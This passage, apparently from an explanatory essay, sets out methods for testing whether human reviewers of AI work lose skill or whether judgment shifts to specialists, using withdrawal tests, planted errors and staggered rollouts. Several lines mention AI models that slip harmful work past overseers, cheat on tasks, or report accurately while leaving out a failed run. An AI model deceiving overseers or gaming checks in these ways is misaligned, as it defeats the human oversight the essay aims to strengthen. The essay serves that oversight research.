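| Skill loss | Falls, even with plenty of time and a reward for accuracy | Normal if newcomers still learn by hand | No particular change | Falls | No particular change |
| Missed formation | Steady | Lower than earlier newcomers' at the same stage | No particular change | Falls as veterans leave | Weak among newcomers if design draws on the missing skill |
| Inattention | Low in ordinary work, normal when people concentrate | Same as for veterans | Often rises | Falls in ordinary work, recovers when people concentrate | No particular change |
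| Relocation | May fall among people who gave up the work; holds or rises among those who took it over | Depends on the newcomer's role | Depends on the new division of work | Holds or rises | Rises among people who now do these tasks |

Total detection with AI off is the best guide to whether the organisation still has the judgment. The test should turn off any grading model that nobody can second-guess but keep rules that people wrote, such as the engineer's check on refunds. If detection then collapses, the organisation was relying on the model for judgment it didn't have itself.

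### Why individual scores are not enough

Suppose five reviewers each catch 70% of faulty transcripts. Their company buys an AI tool, and two years later it tests all five without the tool. One reviewer, who has become a specialist in difficult cases, now catches 90%, while the other four catch 40% each. Everyone's false-alarm rate hasn't changed, so these differences reflect a change in sensitivity rather than criterion.

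The average reviewer has gone from 70% to 50%. What the team catches depends on who reads the faulty transcripts.

| Share of faulty transcripts the specialist reads | Calculation | Team's detection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 × 90% | 90% |
| Two-fifths | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% | 60% |
| One-fifth (work spread evenly) | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% | 50% |

Average individual skill fell by the same amount in all three cases, but in the first case the team performs better than it ever did. In the second, some judgment has moved to the specialist, but not enough to make up for what the others lost. The specialist would have to read three-fifths of the faulty transcripts to get the team back to 70%.

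An AI tool could help by choosing which transcripts the specialist reads. Suppose the two-fifths it selects include four-fifths of the faulty ones, and the team then catches 80% of all faulty transcripts. If the tool fails and the specialist gets a random two-fifths, detection drops to 60%. If the specialist is on holiday, it drops to 40%. A company that looked only at its everyday results would see an improvement from 70% to 80%.

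### Planned work without AI

In a withdrawal test, people do some of their work without the AI, on dates the organisation chooses in advance. Waiting for the tool to break down is a poor substitute because, as Gan and Gan point out, a software change or an unusually difficult task could disable a checker and also make the work harder.

One proposed test is to score the reviewers alone, the checker alone and the two together on the same cases. The model assumes the two sources of evidence add up, so reviewers with a d′² of 2.71 and a checker with 6.25 should together reach 8.96. If they reach only 7, the reviewers may be deferring to the checker, or their evidence may overlap with the checker's. A checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" also discards information, which would account for some of the gap. Skill loss would instead lower the reviewers' solo score below 2.71.

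The Norwegian colonoscopy trial was a withdrawal test, and the results for individual doctors show how little can be concluded from an average. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced, and three found them more often. One doctor's detection rate fell from 36% to 29% and another's rose from 14% to 28%, although the 28% comes from only 47 examinations. For the less experienced doctors, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may get better or worse over such a period anyway. A comparison group of doctors who never used the AI would have helped separate those changes from its effects.

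People may also give up during a withdrawal test, as some did after Liu and colleagues took the AI away. A test of overseers should therefore count abandoned cases separately from wrong verdicts and reward accuracy.

Working without AI is slow, and it would be wrong to withhold a useful tool when a mistake could hurt someone. Trattner recommends simulations or past cases for high-stakes decisions. Estimating people's unaided skill from their everyday scores with the tool would avoid the problem, but such estimates can be inaccurate. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a forecast of this kind was too high by an average of 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute for people who had used AI, and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't.

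### Seeded errors

Testers can plant known faults in work that somebody has already checked, because real faults are often too rare to test people with and experts may disagree about whether they are faults. For reviewers of AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest planting sign errors, inappropriate statistical tests, and leaks of test data into the training data.

Researchers in AI control, a branch of safety research that prepares for models that try to get harmful work past their overseers, already produce suitable seeds by having models attempt such attacks. Some of the field's safety procedures assume that a person who audits an attack will recognise it. Gan and Gan propose testing that assumption by repeatedly scoring auditors, over time, on the outputs that an AI monitor flags.

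A test with planted errors also needs sound work, so that testers can count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems, but its design would also work for testing people. For each scientific paper, the researchers made one clean copy and three copies with up to four planted errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. They spread the errors across copies because few real papers contain that many.

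Individual scores are erratic when each document contains few errors. If a reviewer finds all five planted errors, the hit rate is 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard correction, which adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. Five out of five then counts as 5.5/6, or 92%, and four out of five as 4.5/6, or 75%. That single miss lowers d′ by about 0.7, which is more than the transcript team's entire drop in the example, from 2.12 to 1.53. Testers therefore need to combine results from many documents before they judge anyone.

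Seeded faults also test only whether people can find the kinds of fault that were planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. People may be better or worse than AI at noticing what is missing, but a test with only false statements and altered numbers wouldn't show which. Omissions matter in AI oversight because a model's report may be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a failed run.

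The proportion of seeds can change how people behave. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a platform where people compete to label medical images. The 290 participants looked for blast cells, which can be a sign of cancer. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback on those. The rest stood in for real work, and the share of them showing blast cells was kept at 20%. When 20% of the known-answer images also showed blast cells, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the real work. When half of the known-answer images showed them, participants missed fewer in the real work but raised more false alarms.

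A company that planted faults in half of its test cases could make its reviewers more suspicious in the same way, and so overestimate how many faults they normally catch. Faults are also easier to miss when people expect few of them. In another experiment that Epping and colleagues analysed, students who knew that only 10% of the images showed blast cells missed 51% of those that did. A realistic test should therefore contain faults at about their natural rate, but when faults are rare, the test has to be large. If one transcript in a hundred is faulty, a test with 100 faulty transcripts also needs 9,900 sound ones.

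Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted faults, which might be tidier than real ones or turn up in files that nobody had a reason to change. Peh and colleagues note that once a test item circulates among candidates, it no longer measures what it did. Scores could then rise without reviewers getting better at finding real faults. A company could check for this by mixing planted faults with real ones and asking experienced colleagues to guess which are which. If they usually guess right, the planted faults are too easy to recognise.

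Seeded faults can help separate inattention from skill loss if the company announces some tests and hides others. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of the faults in an announced test with plenty of time, but only 45% of similar faults in their ordinary queue. They are then missing many faults they can recognise, perhaps because of what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". If they catch 45% in both, a lighter workload probably won't help much.

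Hidden tests, like timing people's reviews, are surveillance. Reviewers who fear for their pay or jobs have good reason to flag anything slightly odd, which changes the criterion the company is trying to measure. The company could report only team results to managers and give individual results to the reviewer and a trainer, though this protects people less in a team of three. It could also tell reviewers that it plants faults without saying where, which is fairer than complete secrecy but may make them more watchful than usual. Someone also has to remove every planted fault before it reaches a customer.

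### Repeated tests and comparisons of newcomers

Testing the same people before and after the tool arrives requires a second set of cases as difficult as the first, which is hard to guarantee. Trattner recommends rotating matched sets of cases. Half the reviewers take set A first and set B later, and the other half do the reverse. If set B is harder, it lowers the later scores of the first half and the earlier scores of the second, so the difference in difficulty largely cancels out.

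Luck is another problem. A reviewer who happened to do very well on the first test will probably do worse on the next, without having lost any skill. Gan and Gan want to estimate how much skill survives from one test to the next, and luck would make it seem to fade faster than it does. To correct for this, they split each test in half and use one half to adjust for luck in the other.

Some reviewers will leave before the second test, and they may differ from those who stay. The tests are also practice, so they can change the skill they measure. If reviewers judge 200 cases without AI every three months, they may keep a skill that their untested colleagues are losing.

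Repeated tests are less useful for detecting skills that newcomers never developed, because newcomers have no earlier skill to compare with. The closest comparison is with previous newcomers at the same stage. For example, a company could test people hired after the tool arrived at the end of their first year, using the same kind of test that earlier recruits took at that point. Even then, the company may have changed whom it hires, and the AI that the recruits are judging will have changed too.

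Comparing newcomers with today's veterans can be misleading. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps more often than the experienced ones even before they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the less experienced doctors may have looked more carefully or overestimated the polyps' size. Newcomers who match today's veterans could also have learned less than earlier newcomers did. A company that hires enough people could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing half of its recruits to spend their first months on raw transcripts, then testing all the recruits without AI.

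### Tracing who decides the hard cases

If reviewers have got worse, someone else may now be making the judgments they used to make. An investigator can check this by following a sample of difficult cases through the organisation and recording who noticed the problem, what the AI had already told them, who could have overruled the AI, and whose decision stood. If most disputes now go to two specialists, the organisation can test those two on the kind of case they decide.

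Approval records aren't enough to tell skill loss from relocation, because the person who signs off may only be confirming an AI's draft. Peh and colleagues are developing a test of how well people work with AI, and part of it would help. After candidates submit their work, the testers switch off the AI and ask short questions about what the work says or does. In an earlier study that they cite, about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test.

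An overseer could answer similar questions, such as which evidence in the transcript decided the verdict. A good answer shows that the overseer understood the verdict but doesn't prove that the verdict was right. Peh and colleagues give credit for an accurate description of faulty work and mark down the fault separately, which seems sensible for overseers too.

Tracing misses difficult cases that nobody recognised as difficult. If a model cheats cleverly and the reviewer approves the transcript in ten seconds, there is no dispute to trace. Adding seeded cases to the sample would partly fix this.

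Relocation also predicts that people get better at the work they have moved to. Suppose evaluators now design tests for cheating. Testers could run each evaluator's test on some models that they have trained to cheat and some that they haven't, and see how well it tells them apart. But the evaluators would normally use AI to design the test, and the AI might do a good job by itself. Peh and colleagues deal with this by first measuring how often the AI succeeds alone:

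chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × F

Here c is the AI's success rate when it works alone, and F is the chance that the evaluator can do the human part of the task. If c is 50% and F is 40%, the evaluator passes 70% of the time, which makes them look much more skilled than they are. For people of middling ability, a test also needs three times as many of these tasks to measure skill as precisely as it would with tasks the AI always fails. The company has to measure c again whenever it changes its AI model.

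### Trattner's two measures

Trattner has separate measures for how much a tool helps today and for how using it has changed people.

The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the difference that practising with AI, instead of doing something else, makes to people's later unaided scores. It is the same transfer effect already calculated for the puzzle experiment, but Trattner's full version also requires testing people on new claims after a delay, such as one or two weeks.

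The Tool-Removal Cost is the immediate effect of having the tool. Researchers measure it by taking people who have had the same kind of practice and randomly deciding who has the tool for the next claims.

Tool-Removal Cost = average score now with the tool − average score now without it

Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which people later score 70% when checking alone if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised without it and 60% if they didn't practise. The transfer effect of AI practice is therefore zero compared with unaided practice and +10 points compared with no practice, so people still learn something from it. If the tool also raises people's scores by 20 points while they use it, Trattner calls the result "verification on loan" relative to unaided practice, because they end up no better at checking alone than if they had practised without the tool.

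Neither measure can replace the other. Suppose reviewers score 70% alone and 85% with a tool, and a better model then raises the second figure to 95%. The Tool-Removal Cost rises from 15 points to 25, although the reviewers' own skill hasn't changed. People who practised with a poor tool might score the same with and without it, which makes their Tool-Removal Cost zero, yet do worse alone than people who had practised unaided. An organisation needs the Tool-Removal Cost to know what would happen if the tool failed, and the transfer effect to decide how to train future reviewers.

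Even a careful experiment can fail to measure skill loss or relocation cleanly. Trattner describes a study in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and some worked from sources without AI. In a test straight afterwards, the answer-first group got 88.6% right with AI and 69.2% without it, while the evidence-first group got 92.1% and 64.3%. But everyone in these two groups had the AI for the first four claims and not for the last four, so tiredness could explain some of the drop.

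About eight days later, 474 people returned and judged new claims without the AI's answers. The researchers found no clear difference between the two AI groups, but they couldn't rule out one larger than five percentage points. Trattner wants researchers to decide beforehand how small a difference must be to call two methods equally good.

Neither measure alone shows that anyone has lost a skill. Both describe individuals, so neither can distinguish between the three versions of the five-reviewer team.

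### A staggered rollout with separate training

Gan and Gan propose an experiment that would come closer to identifying the cause of a decline. It needs several teams that do the same recurring task, using cases that independent experts can judge or researchers can plant faults in. The researchers first test everyone without AI, then give the checking tool to a few teams at a time, in random order, until every team has it. During the rollout, teams differ in how long they have used the tool, and some have not used it yet.

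Giving teams the tool at different times helps separate its effect from other changes. If every team's unaided score drops in March, the cause may be a harder set of cases or a busy month. If scores drop mainly in teams that have had the tool for a while, the tool is a more likely cause. Throughout the experiment, the researchers also record how much people rely on the tool and how much unaided practice and training they get.

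Researchers would use a separate random draw to decide who gets extra training to replace the lost practice. If unaided scores fall only in the group without the training, lost practice probably caused the fall. If they fall equally in both groups, either something else caused it or the training didn't work. Gan and Gan caution that an hour of training may not teach as much as an hour of the work it replaces, so researchers have to measure what people learned, not just the hours they trained.

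The tests would have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8 for reviewers with a d′² of 2.71, who catch 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that false-alarm rate, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 32% to 68%.

In Gan and Gan's example, a reviewer who gets no practice or training loses only 0.37 in d′² per period. Each test would need roughly 3,800 faulty and 3,800 clean cases for that loss to be twice the standard error of the difference between two tests. No reviewer could do that many, but about 40 reviewers could do 100 of each, provided they all lose skill at a similar rate. Waiting longer between tests also helps, because the loss in the example grows to about 1.4 after five periods. Adding clean cases, which are usually easier to find, helps too. With 400 clean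 cases instead of 100, the standard error of d′ falls from about 0.25 to 0.16.

The teams that most need to tell skill loss from relocation may be too small for a staggered rollout. A specialist evaluation team of ten people, for example, can't be divided into enough groups. Several organisations could run the experiment together, but they would have to share test cases, and cases that circulate widely soon stop being a fair test.

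### Results that would decide between the explanations

The skill-loss explanation would be doubtful if veterans' unaided d′ stayed the same after two years of much less practice, in a test large enough to detect a fall that matters. It would also be doubtful if their scores fell but recovered as soon as they had more time and a reward for accuracy, which would suggest inattention. If scores fell equally in teams that hadn't yet received the tool, people might be getting worse, but AI would be an unlikely cause.

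It would be evidence against relocation if the organisation's total detection with AI off fell and no one could find a person or written rule that catches what the reviewers now miss. The evidence would be stronger if the people who supposedly took over the hard cases did no better on them than everyone else, or couldn't explain their verdicts without the AI.

If people trained with AI did as well as earlier recruits at the same stage, with neither group using AI in the test, it would seem unlikely that training with AI had kept them from learning the skill. Inattention would seem an unlikely cause of missed faults if reviewers missed as many in a well-paid, unhurried test as in their daily work.

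Many of the figures that organisations already collect are compatible with both skill loss and relocation. These include fewer comments per change, a steady revert rate and a larger gap between scores with and without AI. A lower average d′ is also compatible with both, as the five reviewers show. Even a fall in total detection doesn't rule out a partial relocation. The team whose specialist reads two-fifths of the faulty transcripts catches 60% of them, compared with 50% if the transcripts were split evenly.

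Some results would support both explanations. If veterans' unaided d′ fell while total detection with AI off held steady, the veterans would have lost skill and the organisation would have kept it elsewhere. Two honest studies of this company could reach different conclusions, like the case studies and workforce statistics that Spenner compared, if one tested the veterans and the other counted what the company caught.
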